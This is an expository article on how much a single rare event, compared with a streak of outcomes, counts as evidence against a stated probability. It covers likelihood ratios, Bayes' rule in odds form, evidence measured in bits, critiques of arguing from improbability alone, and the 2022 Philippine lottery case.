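# Comparing a rare event with a streak as evidence against a stated probability

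## Stated chances and the likelihood ratio

A stated chance is the probability that someone claims for an event. An engineer who rates a part at one failure in 10,000 uses has stated a chance, and so has a gambler who says a coin is fair, since a fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2. Later events can give reason to doubt a stated chance. How much doubt a particular event justifies is a question in the theory of statistical evidence, a subject in both statistics and philosophy.

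Suppose that the part fails the first time anyone uses it, and that the coin lands heads 14 times running. A run of the same outcome in successive trials is called a streak, and a fair coin produces this one about once in every 16,384 sets of 14 tosses. To judge whether the failure or the streak gives more reason to doubt the stated figure, we need to know how probable each result would have been if the stated figure were false. Comparing 1 in 16,384 with 1 in 10,000 leaves this out, so it can't show that the coin is more suspect.

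### Likelihoods and alternatives

In statistics, a likelihood is the probability of the observed result if a given hypothesis is true. If the stated chance of heads is 1/2, for example, five heads in a row have a likelihood of 1/32. "Likelihood" and "probability" are synonyms in everyday English, but the statistician R. A. Fisher gave "likelihood" its technical sense in 1922. The difference lies in what a person already knows. Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon'*, illustrates it with a weather forecast that puts the chance of rain at 65% on Wednesday, 20% on Thursday, 5% on Friday and 1% on Saturday. Someone who knows that today is Thursday and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only Thursday's figure. Someone who wakes from unconsciousness, sees rain and wonders what day it is has to compare the figures for all the days. Rain supports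 Wednesday over Thursday by 0.65/0.20, or 3.25 to 1, and Thursday over Saturday by 20 to 1. If Friday's figure had been 100%, the same rain would have favored Friday.

A person who doubts a stated chance knows the result and is asking which hypothesis explains it. An alternative is a rival hypothesis under which the result has a different probability. The likelihood ratio is the result's probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the stated chance. A ratio above 1 counts against the stated chance, a ratio below 1 counts in its favour, and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither hypothesis.

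The alternative has to be definite enough to give the data a probability. "The chance of heads is 3/4" is definite enough, but "the coin favours heads" covers every chance above 1/2, and five heads are far more probable at 0.99 than at 0.51. One remedy is to average the likelihoods over the possible chances, weighted by their plausibility, which turns the likelihood ratio into a Bayes factor. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015), in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, work through an invented case in which buttered toast falls 50 times and lands butter-down 30 times. If the butter makes no difference, the probability of exactly 30 such landings is 0.042. If toast tends to land butter-down, and chances near 1/2 get most of the weight, the average probability is 0.066, so the Bayes factor in favour of the tendency is only about 1.6. The same data favour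 a butter-down tendency over a butter-up tendency by a factor of about 9.8. Morey and colleagues therefore hold that evidence for or against a hypothesis is always relative to another hypothesis.

The figure of 1/32 for five heads also depends on independence, which means that the outcome of one trial does not change the probabilities of another's. If trials are independent, the probability of several outcomes together is the product of their separate probabilities, here 1/2 multiplied by itself five times. Whether tosses are independent depends on the hypothesis being assumed. They are independent if the coin is known to be fair, or known to have two heads. But someone who initially thought the two kinds of coin equally probable, and has just seen four heads, should put the chance of a fifth at about 97%, because the four heads make the two-headed coin much more probable.

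### Bayes' rule in odds form

The likelihood ratio measures what the result contributes to the comparison. A reasonable opinion afterwards also depends on how plausible the alternative was to begin with. The prior odds express how probable the alternative is relative to the stated chance before anyone takes the result into account, and the posterior odds express the same thing afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

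posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of any hypothesis given a result equals its prior probability times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the result. Dividing this expression for the alternative by the same expression for the stated chance cancels the overall probability. This is useful in practice because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, working out the overall probability requires listing every hypothesis that might account for the result, while the odds form compares two hypotheses at a time.

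Five heads in a row has a probability of 1/32 under the stated chance of 1/2 and a probability of 1 if the coin has two heads, so the likelihood ratio is 32 to 1 in favor of two heads. If the coin came at random from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and the rest are fair, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 32 to 1, so the probability that the coin has two heads is 32/33, or about 97%. If the bag held one two-headed coin for every 1,000 fair ones, the prior odds would be 1 to 1,000 and the posterior odds 32 to 1,000, and the probability of two heads would be only about 3%.

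| Heads in a row | Likelihood ratio | Probability of two heads, prior odds 1 to 1 | Probability of two heads, prior odds 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 94% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 3.1% |

A single tail would reduce the likelihood ratio to zero and rule out a two-headed coin, but some tails are compatible with a less extreme bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses, and compares a chance of heads of 1/2 with a chance of 3/4. The number of possible orders for the 72 heads is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels, leaving a likelihood ratio of about 17,800 to 1 against the fair coin. Someone who began by thinking fairness 100 times as plausible as a chance of 3/4 would end with odds of about 178 to 1 against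 fairness.

### Evidence in bits

Each head in the table doubles the likelihood ratio, because a head is twice as probable from a two-headed coin as from a fair one. When results are independent under both hypotheses, their likelihood ratios multiply. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this multiplication into addition and measures the evidence in bits, with one bit for each factor of two. Five heads are therefore five bits of evidence for a two-headed coin over a fair one. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior odds is the logarithm of the prior odds plus the bits of evidence. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 are very nearly −10 bits, so five heads bring the total to about −5, and five more would make the two hypotheses about equally probable.

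The amount a result adds can be negative. Good's *Weight of Evidence* compares a fair die with a loaded one that lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so it adds one bit to the case for loading. Any other result is only 4/5 as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts about a third of a bit.

Alan Turing kept accounts this way in 1940 and 1941 while breaking codes at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good was his main statistical assistant. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, recalls that Turing used logarithms to base 10 and called the unit a ban, after Banbury, the town where printers made the codebreakers' scoring sheets. A deciban, a tenth of a ban, multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good thought this was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that people can perceive by intuition. Five heads are worth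 15 decibans.

Turing also noticed that if a hypothesis is true, the average likelihood ratio against it is exactly 1. For example, five tosses of a fair coin produce five heads once in 32 times, which gives a ratio of 32 in favour of the two-headed coin. The other 31 times they include a tail and the ratio is zero, so the average is 1. Strong evidence against a correct stated chance is therefore possible but rare. For any alternative fixed before the trial, the probability of a ratio of 32 or more is at most 1 in 32.

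The statistician Richard Royall judged the strength of a likelihood ratio by comparing it with a run of black balls drawn from an urn, where each draw doubles the ratio in favour of the hypothesis that all the balls are black. Dudbridge (2022), in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*, reports that Royall regarded three such draws, a ratio of 8, as "fairly strong" evidence and five, a ratio of 32, as "strong". These labels are conventions, and a label alone is not enough to judge how probable a hypothesis is. In the example of the bags of coins, the same "strong" evidence left one coin almost certainly two-headed and the other almost certainly fair.

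### Improbability, evidence and belief

These calculations use the law of likelihood. Under this law, a result supports hypothesis A over hypothesis B exactly when it is more probable if A is true than if B is true, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the law in 1965, and the statisticians A. W. F. Edwards and Royall built accounts of evidence on it. According to *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026), this school found Bayesian statistics too subjective and thought that methods based on long-run error rates wrongly focused on decisions instead of evidence. Its members therefore report likelihood ratios and leave prior odds to the reader. They have to adopt the law as an axiom, whereas a Bayesian can derive it from Bayes' rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the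 Law of Likelihood* points out. The law is still disputed, and Vieland (2016) recounts that Hacking later questioned whether the size of the ratio has any fixed meaning.

Even someone who accepts the law can easily confuse three questions about a surprising result: how improbable it is if the stated chance is right, how strongly it favours an alternative, and what to believe afterwards.

Surprisal, the base-2 logarithm of one over a result's probability, is a convenient measure of how improbable the result is under the stated chance. Fourteen heads in a row from a fair coin have a surprisal of 14 bits, and an event with a stated chance of 1 in 10,000 has about 13.3. These figures involve no alternative, so they do not yet measure evidence. The evidence for an alternative is the result's surprisal under the stated chance minus its surprisal under the alternative.

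Two equally improbable results can provide very different amounts of evidence. *The Ghost of Statistics Past*, an online essay on probability, compares 20 heads in a row with a particular jumbled sequence of 12 heads and 8 tails. A fair coin has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing each sequence, so each carries 20 bits of surprisal. A two-headed coin is certain to give 20 heads, so all 20 bits count as evidence for it. The jumbled sequence would be improbable from any coin. *The Ghost of Statistics Past* notes that even the best-fitting coin, which has a 12/20 chance of heads, makes this sequence less than twice as probable as a fair coin does. That ratio gives about 0.6 bits of evidence for the best-fitting coin.

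Two results can also be equally strong evidence when one is much less probable than the other. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the example of a collector who can gather oysters in two bays. In the first bay, 4% of oysters with pearls are blue and 8% of empty oysters are blue. In the second, the percentages are 13% and 26%. Blue oysters are much rarer in the first bay, but in both bays an oyster with a pearl is half as likely to be blue as an empty one, so a blue shell is one bit of evidence against a pearl.

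Even very strong evidence can leave a hypothesis improbable. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, on Read the Sequences, describes a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a set of boxes that test them. Each box always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time, independently of the other boxes. If ten boxes beep for a ticket, the likelihood ratio is more than a million to one, or 20 bits, in favour of its being the winner. But about 125 losing tickets would pass the same test, so the ticket is still probably a loser. It takes 14 boxes, or 28 bits, to raise the odds to about 2 to 1 in its favour.

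The 14 heads are more improbable than the failed part by 0.7 bits. The strength of either result as evidence against its stated chance depends on what else might have produced it, such as a loaded coin or a badly made part, and on how probable the result would have been in that case.

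## Whether an improbable result counts against a stated chance by itself

Many people argue straight from the improbability of a result to a doubt about the stated chance, without mentioning any alternative. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the stated chance is right, this result was very improbable.
2. The result happened.
3. So the stated chance is probably wrong.

The argument from improbability, which philosophers call probabilistic modus tollens, resembles a valid form of deduction called modus tollens. In modus tollens, a hypothesis rules out a result, the result happens, and so the hypothesis must be false. For example, a two-headed coin cannot land tails, so a coin that has just landed tails does not have two heads. The probabilistic version replaces "cannot" with "almost certainly will not". Its critics accept that both premises are often true but deny that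 the conclusion follows.

### Counterexamples

The philosopher Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, imagines someone drawing the seven of hearts. If the deck is normal and the draw is random, the probability of drawing this card is 1/52. Drawing it is no reason to conclude that the deck is probably abnormal or the draw probably not random.

Setting the limit lower than 1/52 doesn't help, because a correct theory can give the observed results a probability below any limit. The biologist Richard Dawkins set a far lower one when he proposed rejecting any theory under which life on Earth had a probability below 1 in 100 billion billion, roughly one over the number of planets in the universe. Sober's counterexample is a roulette wheel with a 1/38 chance of double zero on each spin. If double zero comes up 100 times in 3,800 spins, exactly the expected number, the probability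 of that exact sequence of results is (1/38)<sup>100</sup> × (37/38)<sup>3,700</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>201</sup>. Every further spin makes the whole record less probable, and a typical record from this wheel falls below Dawkins's limit after about 380 spins.

Pollard and Richardson suggested another counterexample in 1987, and Cohen spelled it out in 1994. An American is very probably not a member of Congress, which has only 535 voting members. By the argument from improbability, a person who is a member of Congress is therefore probably not an American, although only Americans can be members.

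Widaman (2023), in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, replies that the example puts the probability in the wrong premise. In Widaman's account, researchers start by stating flatly that a certain result will not occur if the hypothesis is true, and are uncertain whether the result really occurred or was only a fluke. This doesn't help with a stated chance. Widaman rejects the statement that no American is a member of Congress because it is false, but it is also false that a fair coin never lands heads 14 times in a row. Nobody doubts that the 14 heads came up, and the argument was supposed to settle whether they were a fluke.

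### Royall's urn

A weaker version of the argument drops the word "probably". Perhaps an improbable result counts against the stated chance to some degree, even if it doesn't show that the stated chance is wrong or probably wrong.

Sober uses an example from Royall to show that a result can support a hypothesis that made it improbable. A man sends his valet to fetch an urn, then draws one ball to test the hypothesis that 2% of the urn's balls are white. The ball is white. The hypothesis gave this only a 2% chance, so by the weaker argument the ball counts against it. But suppose the man owns just two urns, and only 0.0001% of the balls in the other one are white. A white ball is then 20,000 times as probable from the 2% urn. If the valet was equally likely to bring either urn, the draw raises the probability that he brought the 2% urn from 50% to 99.995%.

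By Bayes' rule, a result lowers the probability of a hypothesis only if the result is less probable under that hypothesis than it is on average under the alternatives, weighted by their plausibility. Sober likewise treats evidence as relative to an alternative, except when a hypothesis rules a result out completely. For example, a large number of tails in 1,000 coin tosses supports the hypothesis that the coin is fair over the hypothesis that it is strongly biased towards heads, but the same result supports a strong bias towards tails over fairness.

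Sober criticizes the argument that complex organs are too improbable under evolutionary theory to have evolved, and so must have had an intelligent designer. Even if the organs were that improbable under evolutionary theory, the argument's advocates would also need to say how probable they are if someone designed them, and Sober objects that they never do.

### The Philippine lottery of 1 October 2022

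On 1 October 2022, the Grand Lotto in the Philippines drew 9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54, all multiples of nine, and 433 people won. According to Inquirer's *Improbable odds?* (2022), they shared a 236-million-peso jackpot, and the result immediately led to calls for a congressional investigation.

The lottery draws six numbers from 55, which allows 28,989,675 combinations. If the draw is fair, the six multiples of nine have a probability of about 1 in 29 million. Every other combination has the same probability, including 8, 10, 12, 14, 26 and 51, which came up in the next draw on 3 October. According to Scientific American's *How math can reveal lottery fraud*, the mathematician Terence Tao analysed the case that month by asking how probable the multiples of nine would have been if something was wrong with the lottery, a probability that depends on what was wrong.

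Corrupt officials might have picked the winning numbers at random in advance and passed them to accomplices. The multiples of nine would then be just as improbable as in a fair draw, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the result would be no evidence of corruption. More realistically, the officials would have avoided such a conspicuous combination. The ratio would then be below 1, and the result would be slight evidence against this kind of fraud.

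Tao also imagined a cult that worships multiples of nine and rigs the draw to produce them. The result would then be certain, giving a likelihood ratio of 29 million. But there was no reason to suspect such a cult before the draw, and a hypothesis this specific and strange starts with odds so low that it remains negligible even after they are multiplied by 29 million. Another alternative is that a deity sent a sign through a patterned draw. This makes the pattern more likely than under a fair draw, but the sign could have appeared in any of thousands of lotteries, and allowing for that brings the ratio back to around 1.

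A faulty machine that produces only patterned combinations looks like a more promising explanation. If 1,000 such combinations were equally likely, for example, the multiples of nine would be about 29,000 times as probable as in a fair draw. But if the fault persisted, the draw of 3 October should also have had a pattern, and Scientific American treats the lack of one as nearly refuting this explanation.

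Tao concluded that a useful alternative must be reasonably plausible beforehand, make the result much more probable than the stated chance does, and fit what happens afterwards. The cult fails the first condition and the faulty machine fails the third. Ordinary corruption fails the second, though it may well pass the first, since NZ Herald's *'Everything can be explained'* reports that courts had convicted some lottery officials of bribery and other offences over the previous decade.

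The number of winners looks even more suspicious than the numbers drawn. PhilSTAR Life's *Statistical improbability or a miracle* quotes a calculation by Guido David that puts the probability of 433 winners at about 1 in 10<sup>1,224</sup>. That figure holds only if buyers choose their numbers at random, but many choose numbers that form a pattern, and the six multiples of nine lie along a diagonal on the lottery's tickets. If a million tickets were sold, only about one in 2,300 would need that diagonal marked to produce 433 winners. The number of winners is therefore overwhelming evidence that buyers did not choose at random, but it gives little reason to doubt that the draw was fair.

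### Fisher's disjunction and tail probabilities

R. A. Fisher drew the more careful conclusion that when a result occurs that is very improbable under a hypothesis, either the hypothesis is false or something very improbable has happened. Sober agrees that this is true but denies that it is evidence against the hypothesis.

When a result is improbable under a stated chance, either the stated chance is wrong or something improbable happened, and rejecting the stated chance requires setting aside the second possibility. *A logical framework for data-driven reasoning* (2024) identifies the assumption behind this step as the idea that events of small probability normally do not happen. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, connects it with Cournot's principle, which recommends treating sufficiently improbable outcomes as practically impossible. However,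 few soccer players are goalkeepers, so if John is keeping goal, either he does not play soccer or something improbable is true of him, and it would be absurd to conclude that he does not play soccer. *From Observations to Hypotheses* makes the general objection that improbable results differ in kind from impossible ones, however small their probability.

Fisher's significance tests avoid some of the counterexamples by using a tail probability, or p-value, instead of the probability of the exact result. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test is true. Titelbaum gives the example of a class of 16 pupils with an average IQ of 110, in a population whose average is 100. If the pupils are a random sample, the probability of an average of 110 or more is below 0.4%. A researcher who chose a threshold of 1% beforehand would reject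 the hypothesis of random sampling.

Sober's roulette wheel passes such a test easily. The exact record of 3,800 spins has a probability of 1 in 10<sup>201</sup>, but the probability of 100 or more double zeros is about a half. But in Royall's urn, a white ball has a p-value of 0.02 under the hypothesis that 2% of the balls are white. This is below the common threshold of 5%, so the test rejects the hypothesis even though the ball supports it by 20,000 to 1.

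The best defence of significance tests is that they limit how often a true hypothesis is rejected. A test that rejects a coin as unfair whenever its first 14 tosses all land heads will reject only one fair coin in 16,384. A test that rejects a rating of 1 in 10,000 whenever the part fails on first use will reject only one correctly rated part in 10,000. These guarantees require no alternative hypothesis or prior odds, but they don't establish what share of the rejections are correct. Titelbaum imagines scientists who test 1,000 new hypotheses, of which 50 are true. At a 5% threshold, about 47 of the 950 false ones will pass as discoveries. Since at most 50 true ones can also pass, nearly half of the apparent discoveries are false.

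### Surprisal compared with expected surprisal

Another way to judge a hypothesis without an alternative is to compare how surprising the result is with how surprising results should be on average if the hypothesis is true. Arbital's *Strictly confused* calls a hypothesis "strictly confused" when the data are far more improbable under it than it would lead one to expect. A commenter on the page prefers the name "unexpected surprise" and makes the idea more precise. Expected surprisal is the average surprisal of all possible results, weighted by their probability under the hypothesis, and is known in information theory as entropy.

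Suppose someone believes a coin has a 90% chance of heads, and 100 tosses give 50 heads and 50 tails in a jumbled order. If the belief is right, 100 tosses should have a total surprisal of about 47 bits on average, but this sequence has about 174. The person can tell from this difference that something is wrong, even without having considered that the coin might be fair.

This test treats a failed part and a streak of heads very differently, as the first two rows below show.

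| Result | Hypothesis | Surprisal in bits | Expected surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part fails on first use | Failure has a chance of 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.0015 |
| 14 heads, as an exact sequence | Coin is fair | 14 | 14 |
| 14 heads, as a count of heads | Coin is fair | 14 | 3 |
| One particular ticket wins a raffle | All 10,000 tickets have equal chances | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| White ball | 2% of the balls are white | 5.6 | 0.14 |
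| 100 heads, as an exact sequence | Chance of heads is 90% | 15 | 47 |

The expected surprisal for the part is tiny because the part almost always works, and a success carries almost no surprisal. When the part fails, the surprisal is about 9,000 times the average. With a fair coin, every sequence of 14 tosses has the same probability and carries exactly 14 bits, so no exact sequence can be more surprising than expected. According to Arbital, this holds even for 100 heads in a row, where the only reason to doubt that the coin is fair is that a two-headed coin would make the result much more likely.

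The failure's excess surprisal does not show that the failure is strong evidence and the streak is none. Among a million parts whose failure rate really is 1 in 10,000, about 100 will fail on first use, and each failure will have 9,000 times the expected surprisal. In a single trial, a rare event produces this excess whenever it happens, so the excess adds no information beyond the event's improbability. The excess does distinguish the failure from the raffle, where some ticket had to win and every possible winner was equally improbable.

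The test also goes wrong in both directions. If 2% of the balls in an urn are white, drawing a white one carries 40 times the expected surprisal, even though it supports the 2% hypothesis when the only other urn it could have come from has almost no white balls. If a coin has a 90% chance of heads, 100 heads in a row are less surprising than expected, because they are the most probable single sequence. Yet such a coin produces them only about once in 38,000 sets of 100 tosses, and a two-headed coin always does, so the streak favors a two-headed coin.

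Arbital claims only that an excess of surprisal on this test is a reason to look for an alternative, even before people have any idea what it might be. How useful that advice is depends on how complete the list of hypotheses already is. If the valet could have brought only those two urns, there is nothing further to look for. In real cases the list is rarely complete, and after seeing a white ball the owner might reasonably ask whether there is a third urn.

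### What fixes the right description

The streak does have more surprisal than expected when it is described as a count of heads. The number of heads in 14 tosses of a fair coin is usually near seven, and the expected surprisal of that number is about 3 bits, compared with 14 bits for a count of 14. Tail probabilities also depend on how the result is described, so using them requires a reason for choosing one description over another.

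Titelbaum shows that the verdict can depend on which feature of the result is tested. Suppose 20 tosses give HHHTHHHHHTHHHHTHHHHH. The sequence contains 17 heads, and a fair coin produces 17 or more in only about 0.13% of sets of 20 tosses. The longest run of heads is five, and a fair coin produces a run at least that long in about 25% of sets. At the 1% threshold, we would therefore reject fairness if we tested the number of heads, but not if we tested the longest run. The verdicts are reversed for ten heads followed by ten tails, because the number of heads is ordinary but the chance of a run of ten or more heads is only 0.59%.

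One solution is to choose the description before seeing the result. In Arbital's example of choosing it afterwards, someone looks at a jumbled sequence of tosses and points out that the first four read the same backwards, as do the next five. Only one sequence in 16 has this property, but nobody had predicted it, and any sequence has some unusual property of this kind. The same problem arises with the lottery. Exactly one combination consists of six multiples of nine. If the notable fact is that the numbers are evenly spaced, 275 combinations qualify and the probability rises to about 1 in 105,000. If the notable fact is only that the numbers form some pattern, the probability has no definite value. Even the draw of 3 October, which supposedly had no pattern, began with four consecutive even numbers.

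Choosing in advance isn't enough, because a tail probability also depends on the plan for collecting the data. In another example from Arbital, a coin gives five heads and then a tail. If the plan was to toss until the first tail, the p-value is 1/32, or about 3%. If the plan was to toss six times and count the tails, it is 7/64, or about 11%. The likelihood ratio is the same under both plans because it uses only the sequence that occurred. That sequence has a probability of 1/64 if the coin is fair and 1/42 if every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, so the Bayes factor is about 1.5 against fairness. (Arbital's page gives 1/30 instead of 1/42, which is a mistake.)

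A better criterion, which the commenter on Arbital's page mentions, is that a description should keep everything in the data that bears on the hypotheses being compared. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. If the tosses are independent and the only unknown is the coin's constant chance of heads, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order makes no difference. If the alternative is a tossing machine that tends to repeat its last result, the runs matter too. If the coin gives two tails, two heads, two tails and so on, the number of heads will look normal, although a hypothesis of alternating pairs would predict every toss.

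The right description of a result therefore depends on the alternatives to the stated chance, which the test was supposed to do without. Fourteen heads in 14 tosses is an unusually easy case, because the number of heads and the longest run are both at their maximum, and either one gives a probability of 1 in 16,384. The two descriptions agree because a coin biased towards heads and a machine that repeats itself would both tend to produce this streak.

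### Objections to the law of likelihood

The law of likelihood avoids these problems but has difficulties of its own. Suppose someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. This draw is 52 times as probable if every card is an ace of diamonds as it is if the deck is ordinary, so by the law it supports the trick deck. Whatever card comes up will support some trick deck in the same way. As Titelbaum explains, Royall replied that the law is only for comparing pairs of hypotheses, not for deciding what to believe. The ace supports an ordinary deck over a deck of kings, for instance, and a trick deck of aces was very improbable to begin with.

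If the alternative to an ordinary deck is a trick deck made of 52 copies of one card, and every card is equally likely to be the one copied, then the probability of drawing the ace of diamonds is 1/52, the same as from an ordinary deck. A single draw is therefore no evidence for a trick deck in general. The likelihood ratio of 52 arises only if someone picks the alternative to match the card, as the cult did with the lottery numbers.

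The philosopher Branden Fitelson raised a more serious objection in 2007. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary deck and reports that it is a spade. The probability of a spade is 1 if the card is the ace of spades and 1/2 if the card is black, so by the law of likelihood the report favours the hypothesis that the card is the ace of spades over the hypothesis that it is black. But the report proves that the card is black, and leaves only a 1 in 13 chance that it is the ace.

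Some defenders of the law answer that it applies only to hypotheses that cannot both be true. Titelbaum responds with another case, in which the hypotheses meet that condition. In the card game Hearts, a player is about to receive a card face down. The two of hearts would mildly annoy the player, and any other heart or the queen of spades would make them angry. An onlooker glimpses a heart. The probability of a heart is 1 if the player will be mildly annoyed and 12/13 if the player will be angry, so under the law the glimpse favours mild annoyance. Titelbaum thinks it obviously favours anger. A Bayesian measure that compares each hypothesis with its own denial gives that result, since a heart is 36 times as probable if the player will be angry as if not, but only about 4 times as probable if the player will be mildly annoyed as if not.

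Sober responds by using Bayesian methods wherever objective prior probabilities exist, as with a deck of cards, and keeping the law of likelihood for cases without them. Titelbaum finds this unconvincing. If a few unknown cards were missing from the deck, the objective priors would disappear, but the glimpse would still seem to favour anger. And if the law gives wrong answers in the cases people can check, they have little reason to trust it in the others.

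These objections matter less for the odds form of Bayes' rule. Before the glimpse, the odds of mild annoyance against anger were 1 to 13, because one card would cause mild annoyance and 13 would cause anger. Afterwards they were 1 to 12. The likelihood ratio of 13/12 describes this small change correctly, even though anger remains much more probable and has gained far more probability overall. The examples give good reason to doubt that the ratio captures everything people mean by "support", but they don't affect its use in updating the odds between a fair coin and a two-headed one.

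### Surprise without an alternative

*Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) uses "surprise" for the surprisal of a p-value and "evidence" for the Bayes factor. Five heads in a row from a supposedly fair coin carry five bits of surprise whatever the alternative. The Bayes factor against a fair coin is 32 if the alternative is a two-headed coin, but only about 1.2 if the alternative is that the tosser always starts with heads facing up, which gives heads a chance of about 51.5%. If the fifth toss is a tail instead, the p-value is 0.19, which is mildly surprising for a fair coin, but the tosses rule out a two-headed coin.

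A result that would be surprising if a stated chance were true can still be evidence for that chance. Aust and colleagues revive an approximation from the 1930s by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is about three times the p-value multiplied by the square root of the sample size. It applies to p-values below 0.10 and assumes an alternative that spreads its probability over a wide range of effects. A p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of 1.5 in favour of no effect with 100 observations, and a factor of 15 with 10,000. In the larger sample, most effects that the alternative allows would have produced a far smaller p-value. Across 704 published t-tests, the approximation was close to a standard Bayes factor except in very small samples.

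Some defenders of p-values now claim less for them. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, interprets a p-value as a degree of compatibility between a result and a statistical model. A small p-value doesn't contradict the model, because the calculation assumes the model is true, and every result the model allows remains possible. Deciding whether to keep using the model requires other considerations, such as the quality of the data, knowledge of the subject and the consequences of a mistake. Expressing the p-value in bits, as a surprisal, doesn't change this. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) describes surprisal as a benchmark that relates a result to a familiar run of coin tosses, with no universal scale for calling a given number of bits high or low.

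*E-values as statistical evidence* makes the strongest case that there can be evidence against a hypothesis without a believable alternative. It measures this evidence by the winnings from a bet. A bettor pays one dollar for a payoff that would be worth at most one dollar on average if the hypothesis were true. Large winnings are therefore rare if the hypothesis is true, as are large likelihood ratios against it. The bettor doesn't have to believe in any particular alternative.

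For example, in 2005 Ryabko and Monarev showed that ordinary compression programs such as zip can substantially shorten the output of standard random number generators. If the bits were like fair coin tosses, a program could shorten at most one sequence in 1,024 by ten bits or more. Each bit saved doubles the bettor's money. Mathematically, the winnings are still a likelihood ratio, and the program's code lengths define the alternative. But nobody thinks the generator works the way this alternative describes. *E-values as statistical evidence* therefore counts the compression as strong evidence against randomness, but not as evidence for the alternative.

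Counting a winning bet as evidence against a stated chance goes further than Sober's position allows, but it does not justify rejecting the chance just because the result was improbable. The bettor has to choose the bet, or the compression program, before seeing the data, and most improbable sequences win nothing. The winnings also don't determine how probable the hypothesis is afterwards, which still depends on how plausible the other possible causes of the data are. At fair odds, a dollar bet on the part failing at first use would have returned $10,000, and a dollar left on heads for 14 tosses would have grown to $16,384. Someone who made either bet in advance would probably have had a specific suspicion about the part or the coin.

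## One rare event and a streak measured against the same alternatives

Suppose someone states a chance p for an event, and an alternative gives the event a chance q. If the event happens once, the likelihood ratio is q/p. If it happens n times in a row, and the trials are independent under both hypotheses, each occurrence multiplies the ratio by q/p again:

one occurrence: q/p

n occurrences in a row: (q/p)<sup>n</sup>

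*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) compares a coin that lands tails 75% of the time with a fair coin. Each tail is 1.5 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, so ten tails in a row are 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 57.7, times as probable.

Sometimes the event happens on only k of the n trials. Each miss then multiplies the ratio by (1 − q)/(1 − p):

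k occurrences in n trials: (q/p)<sup>k</sup> × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))<sup>n−k</sup>

If q is greater than p, every occurrence raises the ratio and every miss lowers it.

The improbability of a result limits how strong the evidence can be. No alternative can give the result a probability above 1, so the ratio is at most 1/p for a single occurrence and 1/p<sup>n</sup> for a streak, and it reaches that limit only if the alternative makes the result certain. If a part with a stated failure chance of 1 in 10,000 fails once, the ratio is at most 10,000. For 14 heads in a row, the ratio against a fair coin is at most 16,384.

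### Two equally improbable results

Suppose a part said to fail once in 10,000 uses fails on its first use, and a printer said to jam on one job in 10 jams on four jobs in a row. Each result has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the stated chances, so no alternative can make either one more than 10,000 times as probable.

If each event is twice as probable as stated, the likelihood ratio is 2 for the failed part and 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, for the four jams. If the events are three times as probable as stated, the ratios are 3 and 81. If they are ten times as probable, the printer jams on every job, and the ratios are 10 and 10,000.

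The failed part is weak evidence for these alternatives because doubling or tripling a very small chance leaves it very small. If the part's true chance of failure is 2 in 10,000, a failure on the first use is still very unlikely. But doubling the printer's chance of jamming to 1 in 5 raises the probability of four jams from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 625, a ratio of 16. The part's failure would give the same ratio only if its true chance were 16 times the stated one.

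The ranking changes if the alternative specifies the chance itself instead of a multiple of the stated chance. Suppose a hidden fault would make either machine go wrong half the time. That is 5,000 times the part's stated chance but only five times the printer's, so the failed part gives a ratio of 5,000 and the four jams give 5<sup>4</sup>, or 625.

Both results are equally improbable under the stated chances, so the comparison depends only on how probable they are under the alternative. If the alternative gives both events the same chance q, the part fails with probability q and the printer jams four times with probability q<sup>4</sup>. Since q<sup>4</sup> is smaller than q whenever q is between 0 and 1, the single failure is stronger evidence. If the alternative instead multiplies both stated chances by the same number m, the failure becomes m times as probable and the streak m<sup>4</sup>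 times as probable, so the streak is stronger evidence whenever m is greater than 1.

The more realistic comparison depends on what might have gone wrong. An engineer who calculated a failure rate from old records, or from tests under gentle conditions, may have got it wrong by a factor of two or three. One rare failure is weak evidence of an error that size, but a streak can reveal it. A cracked part may fail half the time, however reliable the design is. In that case, a single failure is very strong evidence of a crack because the stated chance of failure is so low.

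A stated chance of 1/2 leaves less room for error, because doubling it makes heads certain. Fourteen heads in a row are about 13 times as probable with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time as with a fair coin, 292 times as probable with a 75% coin, and 16,384 times as probable with a two-headed coin. The slightly biased tosser that Aust and colleagues describe makes 14 heads only about 1.5 times as probable as fair tossing does.

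### Averaging over unknown chances

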